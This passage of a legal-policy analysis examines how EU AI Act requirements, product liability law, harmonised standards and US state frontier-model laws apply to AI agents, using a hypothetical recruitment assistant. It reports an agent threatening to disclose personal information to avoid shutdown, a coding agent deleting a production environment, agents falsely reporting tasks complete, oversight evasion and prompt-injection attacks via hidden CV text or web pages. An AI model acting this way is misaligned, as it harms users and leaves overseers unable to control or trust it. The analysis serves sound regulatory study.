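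Article 25(4) requires the same written agreement with tool suppliers, but only if the system is high-risk, and not if the supplier offers the tool to the public under a free and open-source licence. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce the cooperation that agents require. B also needs to know the supplier to sign a contract, but some agents find tools while they work. B is still responsible for its assistant as a whole, so an authority can turn to B. But B may be unable to inspect a hosted tool, which the supplier can change overnight.

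The Act imposes the fewest duties when private individuals run open-source agents. Private users are not deployers, and the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. Someone could download an open-source agent, connect it to an email account and a bank account, and leave it to sell old furniture for a month. The developer may have to ensure that the agent identifies itself as AI, but nobody has a duty under the Act to monitor what it does. Contract law, civil liability and criminal law still apply to the owner. If the sales become a business, the owner becomes a deployer, but the Act would still impose few duties for an agent that sells furniture.

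When agents from several firms share a task, it can be unclear who deploys each one. In the example, the assistant sent foreign CVs to a translation company's agent that C had never heard of. *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker's commentary on the Commission's transparency guidelines, explains that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Taking that responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control". A company that hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

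By that reasoning, C does not deploy the translation agent. The translation company is both its provider and its deployer, and the service it sells is not high-risk. If an applicant is rejected because the agent mistranslated a qualification, the translation company has not breached any duty for high-risk systems, and C was not responsible for supervising the agent. B and the translation company should perhaps have had a written agreement, but their software connected without either firm's staff knowing.

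### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse and colleagues use these gaps to argue more broadly that responsibility, control and knowledge are divided among the several actors who shape what an agent does, so none of them sees the whole risk. Scholars call this the many-hands problem, and Helen Nissenbaum discussed it in relation to computer systems in 1996.

The Act divides duties among the many actors involved and assumes that a builder or deployer can manage the risks using assurances from firms further up the supply chain. Gardhouse and colleagues think this assumption may fail for agents, because the information may arrive too late or lack detail. A deployer also needs technical means to monitor an agent and override its actions, which written assurances do not provide. When agents from different firms interact, managing the risks requires information about the whole network, and no single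 firm can collect it. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool information that firms already gather under the Act.

Carmakers also depend on hundreds of suppliers, and the law holds the manufacturer responsible for the finished car. The AI Act treats the provider of an AI system in much the same way. The comparison fits B's own sub-agents, which B can test together before sale, but not a translation agent that the assistant chooses during the task, because B never had the chance to test that combination. The many-hands argument is therefore strongest for open networks of agents and weaker for a product that one firm assembles. It is also a legal analysis of how the rules should work, since the high-risk duties have yet to apply to any agent.

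### Moving oversight to the orchestration layer

Hacker and Holweg would concentrate oversight on the orchestration layer, the part of a multi-agent system that coordinates the others. An orchestrator assigns work, passes information between agents, handles contradictory results and pauses for human approval, so it is a natural place to record delegation and to stop it. It can also spread one error to every sub-agent it directs.

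They consider whether the law should go further and create a new category of "GPAI agents" for widely used agents on which other firms build. Providers of these agents would have duties similar to those of model makers. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. It might run on a model too small to trigger the heaviest model duties, and its use is not on the high-risk list, so neither set of rules would fully cover the risk. Dealing with a shared risk once, at the source, would also be cheaper than dealing with it in every product built on the agent.

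Against this, they argue that most of the danger comes from the underlying model, whose maker already has duties. Another layer of rules would burden the small firms that build many agents, and cybersecurity and liability law cover part of the remaining risk. They conclude that reform is not urgent, though the case for it may grow stronger as agents depend less on any one model.

Their proposals are more modest than the "fundamental shift" their abstract calls for. For autonomous agents in high-risk uses, they want rules or guidance that set minimum intervals for human review, define what the reviewer must examine and require a record of the result. This could work well for B's assistant, where one company designs the orchestrator and another supervises it. It would help less when agents from unrelated firms negotiate as equals, because there is no common orchestrator to oversee.

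### Someone started every instance

A defender of the current scheme can reply that some person or firm started each agent instance, directly or through other instances, and that the law can hold that party responsible however many steps lie between. The deployer test supports this reply because it depends on the decision to deploy, not on technical control.

A tribunal in British Columbia reasoned similarly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Hacker and Holweg discuss. It held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate agent. The case does not bind European courts, but it shows that a firm cannot easily disclaim responsibility for software it provides to customers.

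The reply works for C's ranking because C chose the assistant, gave it access to the CVs and acted on the list. C therefore cannot blame a sub-agent.

Holding whoever started an agent responsible fails if nobody can trace them, for instance because the agent ran under a stolen account. It also does little good if the starter is a hobbyist with no duties under the Act and no money to pay damages, or a company run by an AI system with no person in charge. In the translation example, every starter is known, but each started only part of the process, and none started the combination that caused the harm.

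Even when the reply succeeds, it only identifies someone to hold responsible afterwards. C may be held responsible for what a sub-agent did at the fourth level of delegation, even if C had no practical way to prevent it.

### Compensation

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not give injured people a right to sue under it. Someone harmed by an agent can complain to an authority, but must seek compensation under other laws.

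The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on each member state's law.

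The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the claimant need not prove carelessness.

The Directive would not help the rejected applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover lost earnings without such harm, or discrimination by itself. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, most likely against C.

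A patient might have a better claim. Suppose a patient's personal agent reorders a prescription through a pharmacy's agent, which asks a third firm's agent to convert the dose. The patient receives tablets ten times too strong and falls ill. To be compensated, the patient must prove the injury, a product defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

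The injury is easy to prove, but the defect is hard to prove because three firms hold separate logs and each can claim that its agent handled its input correctly. A policy brief from interface, a think tank, identifies the number of actors as one obstacle to liability for agents. Another is the difficulty of showing that anyone could have prevented the harm, given how unpredictable agents are. Strict liability reduces the second obstacle, but in most cases a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

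The Directive also makes proof easier. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. If several firms are liable for the same injury, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them.

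These presumptions still concern a particular product. If each agent behaved as designed and only the combination failed, the patient has to explain why one of the agents was defective. The best argument is probably that an agent which accepts a tenfold change of dose without checking is unsafe by itself. The Directive supports this argument because it requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the allegedly defective one.

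The patient might also want to hold the maker of the personal agent liable for a defect in the conversion agent. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component, including connected software, if the connection was within its control, for example because the manufacturer consented to it. Under the Directive's recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. A firm whose agent can contact any other agent through an open protocol could rely on that passage. The patient would then have to sue the maker of the conversion agent instead, and would have no claim under the Directive if that agent were free software published outside any commercial activity.

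## Applying pre-release safety requirements to agents that act and change

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements are meant to prevent injuries, whereas liability law compensates people after them. A provider must therefore show that its system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. This check, called a conformity assessment, comes from EU product safety law. Nannini and colleagues count more than 70 EU laws built on the same framework, for products as different as toys and pressure vessels. The manufacturer assesses the risks, tests the product, documents the results and declares that it complies. For recruitment software, the provider does all this without an outside assessor.

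The framework works best if the product the customer uses behaves like the one the manufacturer tested. Suppose that in 2028 B sells its office assistant as a high-risk system that it has assessed for recruitment. The assistant will receive files and instructions that B never saw, and it will retain some of them.

### The vending-machine trials

Gardhouse and colleagues recount two trials by Anthropic that show how hard it is to predict an agent's performance. In the first, published in June 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine and had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. The agent found suppliers of speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to employees' tastes, but lost money over the month. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also proposed to deliver products in person,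 wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with improved models and oversight tools, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The system performed much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

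These were informal trials with 2025 models, and newer models may run a shop better. The newspaper's staff may also have tried harder to trick the agent. But good results with users in one office did not carry over to users in the other, which matters for any pre-release test.

### Risk management (Article 9)

Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information.

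An agent may cause harm in ways that nobody listed. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude worked at a simulated company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 9 doesn't adequately address this kind of unforeseen behaviour.

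B cannot foresee every reason its assistant might have for sending a harmful email, but it can decide whether the assistant is able to send one. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing every action the agent can take, every data flow and connected system, and every person affected. B could then decide which actions the assistant may take on its own, which would reduce some unforeseen risks as well as the risks B has already listed. It could also run long simulated hiring rounds that include dishonest applicants and impatient managers.

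### Data governance (Article 10)

Article 10 covers the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The provider must know where the data came from, prepare it properly and check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 10 is suited to failures like that of Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which learned from past hiring data to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities.

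Much of the data that shapes an agent's behaviour arrives after release. If the assistant's memory contains a note that C's manager liked a candidate who had rowed at university, the assistant may start to rank rowers higher. The note is not training data in the usual sense, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The Act separately requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The note might count as input data, but Gardhouse and colleagues read this duty, too, as a one-time check at deployment.

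Testing for bias raises a similar problem. The Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only if they delete it afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent needs these checks repeatedly.

B could comply by starting each vacancy with an empty memory and keeping notes from diary work out of recruitment. It could also supply pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or age, and have C run them every month.

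### Logging (Article 12)

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale.

A program that scores CVs might need to record only the inputs and the scores. An agent's ranking can also depend on memory notes, tool results and the orchestrator's instructions to sub-agents. B would need to record all of these, along with the permissions in force and the model version. The scaffold should write the log, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed they were not.

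Deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If C keeps them for only six months, it will start deleting January's logs in July, which may be when a slow change first becomes visible. Deployers need to keep logs longer for an agent with a long memory.

### Human oversight and the stop function (Article 14)

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

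Suppose the assistant is emailing rejections to sixty applicants, and after forty emails the manager notices that it has used the wrong list. Pressing the stop button prevents the remaining twenty emails but does not undo the forty already sent. The stop command must also reach the assistant's sub-agents, and it may have no effect on another firm's agent that has already accepted a task.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports a more damaging case, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. A coding agent would not usually be high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply. However, a recruitment agent with similar permissions could delete an employer's applicant files.

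Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. In those cases, the system should ask for confirmation before acting, offer a way to undo actions where possible, and let the deployer set which actions need approval. While it waits for approval, the system can continue with work that does not depend on it. For example, the assistant can book interview rooms while the manager decides on the rejections.

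The scaffold has to enforce these pauses because a written instruction to ask permission may fail. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or because its training rewarded evasion.

A manager who has to approve sixty emails may click through without reading them. The legal scholar Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. One approval for the whole list, with the reasons and the doubtful cases on the same screen, would probably work better than sixty separate ones.

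Gardhouse and colleagues identify another gap. B must design oversight measures, but in their reading C has no clear duty to carry them out. That reading may understate C's duties, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures.

### Accuracy and robustness (Article 15)

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

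Testers can measure accuracy only against a correct answer, and some tasks don't have one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct. Ranking job applicants raises the same problem, since two competent managers may prefer different people.

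B can still test parts of the work. It can check whether the assistant copies employment dates correctly, whether the ranking changes when the same CVs arrive in a different order, and whether changing an applicant's name changes their rank. B would then report these narrow results and explain that none of them measures whether the assistant ranked the best applicant first.

The Act does not define consistency. In practice, testers measure how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, so a poor measure of accuracy also produces a poor measure of consistency.

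Robustness means resilience to errors and faults, including those in the system's surroundings. In the earlier example, where a connector dropped the second page of every CV, a robust assistant would compare the page counts and refuse to rank incomplete files. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents best of the three because it does not require one right answer. But they object that the Act focuses mainly on backups and fail-safe plans, which would not detect an agent that gradually starts to pursue the wrong goal.

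### Cybersecurity and hidden instructions

Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could put white text on the white background of her CV, telling the assistant to rank her first and forward the other CVs to an outside address. The model receives this text together with its proper instructions and may follow it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a PromptArmor report in which hidden instructions on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

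They consider the Article's list of attacks ill-suited to agents because it focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. The list does include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which arguably covers prompt injection. The list is less useful against an attack that combines several steps, each harmless by itself.

Nannini and colleagues argue that restrictions on an agent have to be enforced outside the model, and that a prompt such as "do not delete files" is not a security control. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them. B could likewise block outgoing email whenever the assistant reads a document from an applicant.

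This would prevent the theft of the other CVs, but the applicant could still move to first place, because the assistant is permitted to rank applicants. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

Human approval can cover part of the remaining risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. Under this rule, C's assistant could read CVs and propose a ranking, but a person would have to approve the rejections.

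### When a change requires a new assessment

An assistant that passes all these checks may behave differently six months later. Under Article 3(23), such a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the assistant's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

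Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to agents. Choosing tools from a documented list, retrieving documents and adapting within a session are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Updating the model's weights with customers' data may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest case is emergent drift, where an agent combines its tools in new ways or accumulates memories that gradually change how it works.

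### Six months at Company C

Suppose B's assessment covered one version of A's model, a fixed list of tools, and a memory for staff preferences about format and scheduling. C then uses the assistant for hiring from January to June.

| Month | Change | Did B foresee it? | New assessment? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Memory records that the manager wants one-page summaries | Yes | No | The manager |
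| February | B connects a skills-testing service, whose scores feed the ranking | No, B chose it after the assessment | Yes, if the scores affect accuracy or bias | B |
| March | Memory records whom the manager invited, and rankings begin to favour similar people | No | Probably, once accuracy or fairness suffers | Nobody, without repeated tests |
| April | B moves to a new version of A's model | Only if its documented plan covered updates | Probably, if the plan did not and test results change | A and B |
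| May | C's IT staff connect past performance reviews | No | Probably, and C may become the provider | C's IT staff |
| June | The assistant uses its travel-booking browser to look up applicants | No, B assessed the browser for travel only | Probably | B or C, if someone reviews the tool calls |

In February, April and May, someone made a decision that an authority can date. No one made such a decision in March, when the assistant only added short, accurate notes about whom the manager had invited, and no single note made it a different system.

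The European Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, has a test for software changes that fits this case badly. As Nannini and colleagues explain, a software change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- it alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate
- it changes the hazard or increases the risk
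- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service

C's assistant received no update in March, and B did not release it again. The definition in Article 3(23) is easier to meet because it does not require a new release, but an authority would still have to identify the change. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

People at C may not notice the drift either. The manager sees rankings that suit her, because her own choices shaped them. Each applicant sees only one result, and B sees only what is in C's logs.

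A repeated test could reveal the change. Suppose B has the assistant rank fifty invented applications ten times in January, and applicants with a career gap come 25th on average. When B repeats the test in July, their average place is 33rd, and the ten repetitions show that this is more than the usual variation between runs. B then runs the July assistant with January's memory. If the average returns to about 25th, the memory caused the shift. If it doesn't, B can restore the old tools and then the old model.

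*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a test for whether the July assistant is still the system that B assessed. On his account, an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meets those requirements to the same degree. C's assistant still ranks applicants under the same requirements, but it meets the fairness requirement less well. In practice, the test would need a margin of tolerance, or every small variation would create a new system.

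Ferrario also argues that the Act contains no criterion of its own for when two copies count as the same system. By July, each of B's customers has an assistant with a different memory. Evidence from a test with an empty memory may not hold for any of these assistants, so B should also test with memories like those they accumulate.

### Whether drifting agents can comply

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that high-risk agents with untraceable drift could not currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If B doesn't know whether the assistant still behaves as it did in the assessment, B cannot show that accuracy, robustness, human oversight and logging remain adequate. Since the July postponement, the argument concerns what providers of recruitment agents will have to show from December 2027.

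The claim is close to true by definition, since it covers only agents whose drift nobody can trace. It matters in practice only if many agents fit that description. A provider can reply that logs, saved versions of the agent's state and fixed permissions make drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend much the same:

- save the tool list, memory and policies at set intervals
- compare behaviour with the results of the original assessment
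- raise an automatic alert when the difference passes a threshold
- follow a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification

These measures would have addressed much of what happened in the example. Fixed permissions would have confined the browser to travel sites in June. A record of the connected tools would have shown the performance reviews that C added in May. Saved memories and the fifty test applications would have revealed the drift that began in March.

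Other changes would remain hard to trace. B cannot save a copy of A's weights, so it depends on A to keep the old version available for comparison. B also can't restore a changed web page or another firm's agent to its earlier state. Since a model may answer the same request differently each time, a small drift can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Saved memories that contain applicants' details would also have to comply with the storage limits in data protection law.

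The available tests also have weaknesses. Nannini and colleagues report that there are almost no validated methods for evaluating multi-agent systems. They cite an empirical study by Rath, which found that drift is measurable but does not progress steadily, so a quarterly check could miss a sudden change. Gardhouse and colleagues refer to research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they don't, so any invented applications used in a test would have to look real.

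The reply is convincing for an agent with a closed list of tools, a limited memory and a fixed model version, but not for one that finds its own tools and partners and keeps whatever it learns. An agent of the second kind probably could not meet the high-risk requirements with current methods. Tracing a change also does not make it lawful. If B finds that the assistant now disadvantages people with career gaps, B still has to correct this.

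### What the technical standards say

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specific tests and procedures. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing these standards in a joint committee. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will review each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, have it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply.

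The work is late, and the two bodies took unusual steps in 2025 to speed it up. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that on 30 September the two bodies' technical board postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that if the public consultation on a draft, called the enquiry, has a positive result, the bodies skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that a new calendar also sets strict time limits for resolving comments.

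Speeding up standards work can delay provisions for agents. Under the first decision, a proposal for a separate agent standard would probably have had to wait. Under the second, a comment that a draft neglects sub-agents may not lead to changes until the second edition.

The enquiry on the draft quality management standard ended in January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, went out for enquiry in May. The European Commission expects the first standards in 2026, but it will review them only after they are published.

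According to Nannini and colleagues, the drafts do not use "agent" as a formal category, but some of their content is relevant to agents. The risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy. The cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk and gives the example of an email agent that needs only read access.

The drafts are less useful for open-ended work. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the accuracy standard provides metrics and methods but doesn't set how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. International standards have similar gaps. Nannini and colleagues find that a draft ISO standard on human oversight assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, and that an ISO standard on impact assessment has no method for tracing effects through sub-agents.

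Gardhouse and Oueslati want the European standards to specify, before the high-risk duties begin, how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to judge performance on tasks with no clear right answer. B would need this guidance to assess its recruitment assistant.

### Rules for a fixed product and risks that arise in use

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a broader problem, which they call artifact-centric governance. The Act attaches duties to models and systems, but an agent can become riskier after release, as it gains tools and permissions, without any increase in those duties.

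This criticism is strongest for agents outside the high-risk class. The vending-machine agent and Kiro would not have had to meet any of the requirements described here, no matter how much money or infrastructure their owners let them control. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that regulation also address the tools, permissions and interfaces through which agents act. They suggest building on contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the settings where agents act, but leave the details to future work.

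The best defence of the Act is that it fixes a system's purpose and required performance but lets the system's parts change. Ferrario supports this reading. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, and monitoring after sale compares the system with that baseline. After a substantial modification, the old assessment no longer applies. Risk management and logging continue throughout.

Keeping the check before release is also useful in practice because it gives the provider a last chance to correct a design before anyone outside the company gets hurt, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. The check also forces the provider to define acceptable behaviour, and later monitoring needs that definition to judge what the agent does.

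This defence works only if the assistant's purpose is narrow enough to test. An assistant that ranks applicants would meet that condition if it used a closed list of tools and B cleared its memory after each vacancy. If the assistant instead does whatever C's staff type, the defence fails because B cannot set a baseline for tasks it has not identified. To meet the high-risk requirements, B would probably have to remove some of the flexibility that C bought the assistant for.

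## How laws on the most capable models reach agents

B can test its assistant, restrict its permissions and log its actions, but it cannot change the weights of the model that plans each step. Only A can do that, and another group of laws regulates companies like A, which develop the most capable models.

These laws reach agents indirectly, through the developer of a powerful model, who must consider which agents people could build on it and manage the most serious risks. This duty applies whatever an agent is for, so it can cover a coding agent that the high-risk rules leave out. But the laws concern harm on a much larger scale than one unfair ranking, so they would do almost nothing for the applicant whom C rejected.

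### How the EU classifies a model as a systemic risk

One of the two ways a GPAI model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk class is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Article 51(1)(a)). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.

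Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, and the number of people and businesses that use it. Point (e), which matters most for agents, covers the results of capability tests, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can access. The Commission writes on its help desk that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

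A model that gives ordinary answers as a chatbot could therefore enter the class because it performs well on long tasks with tools. But the designation would apply to the model, and its provider would have the duties. An independent firm that wrote the scaffold that made the model effective would have no new duties.

### What model makers must do about agents

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

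- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

Article 55 doesn't mention agents. The details are in the GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. The Commission notes that the Code's Safety and Security part concerns only the small number of providers with duties under Article 55. In a statement reproduced with that part in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

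One of the Code's recitals states that the chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems. But the same recital extends the risk assessment, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, to the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available while the model runs. A provider therefore has to consider scaffolds it did not write.

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists possible sources. Many of these describe agents, including the abilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and self-replicate, and a tendency to collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems.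 Other sources depend on how people set up an agent, such as its access to tools and other AI models, the degree of human oversight, and the ease of running many copies in parallel.

The Code also affects how A tests its model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can do. The tests must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the model's expected use. Examples of how to do this include scaffolding, tools and extra computing power.

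To learn what an agent built on its model could do, a developer has to test the model with the tools, memory and time an agent would have. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the model can break into a company network. In a chat window, the model may write a plausible plan with an error in the third step, and the test ends there. The model may find the error and get in if the developer gives it a command line, a memory of failed attempts and two days to work.

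The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by capability. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

Once the model is released, the Code requires A to monitor it in any agent that A sells, but A has no equivalent duty for B's assistant. A can choose other monitoring methods from a list, such as user feedback, analysis of the model's inputs and outputs, and searches of public forums. It must also document how its model fits into AI systems, but only as far as it knows. Through its paid service, A can see the tool call that the model writes for B's assistant, but not what happens in C's mailbox afterwards. If A had published the weights, it might not even see the tool call.

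The Code lists "safe ecosystems of AI agents" among its possible safeguards, and gives model identification, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools as examples. A provider may use these techniques, but it can also comply by using other adequate safeguards.

### What counts as foreseeable integration

The Code does not define how far ahead A must look. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider this one of the most urgent questions for the AI Office, because the duties already apply.

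A cannot test every possible agent. Thirty tools that a builder can connect or leave out allow more than a billion combinations, even before anyone varies the instructions or the memory. An office assistant with access to email is clearly foreseeable. It is less clear whether A must foresee that someone will connect its model to nineteen others and give the group control of a company's payments. The Code doesn't state how likely a design has to be before A must foresee it, or whether A must ask its customers what they are building.

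Some of its provisions help. The safety margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, so A cannot assume that scaffolds will stay as they are. A's report to the AI Office must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. For example, A could write that its conclusion assumes no available scaffold lets the model work reliably for more than two days without help. If someone then published a scaffold that did, A would know that it has to review its conclusion.

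A careful provider would probably test its model in the strongest scaffolds available, leave a margin and state its assumptions. But another provider could test with one modest scaffold of its own and argue that no others were reasonably foreseeable. Without guidance, the AI Office would have to decide case by case which scaffolds were foreseeable, perhaps after something has gone wrong.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also ask what would count as adequate protection against loss of control for agents. A can train its model to accept being shut down, filter requests and cut off a customer's access, but B controls the stop button and C controls many of the permissions. The Code lists safeguards like A's but doesn't specify how much A may rely on B and C, or how A should reduce risks that arise only when agents interact.

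### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, their term for the models trained with the most compute. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy of California's law from a database of AI laws. Before New York's law took effect, the state rewrote it on the model of California's, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new wording. Illinois followed with SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

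| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; published framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
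| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the earlier version had a second test, which limited coverage to models whose training computation had cost more than $100 million. With that test gone, the thresholds in all three states are "materially identical", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

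The compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. It determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and the revenue test determines how many duties the company has. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a very powerful model would have only the lighter duties.

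All three laws count the computation used in later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with that of the original run. This matters for agents because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to teach models to complete long tasks with tools. If A used 6 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 5 × 10^25 on training the model to do office work, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the laws. Work on the scaffold doesn't count, even if it makes the agent far more capable.

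The rules on internal use cover agents that haven't been released to customers. A developer may let its newest model write code and run experiments inside the company for months before release. The framework must address risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls meant to oversee it. The EU rules are less clear. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release, but recital 97 of the AI Act suggests that model duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that only writes research code for A's engineers might fit that description.

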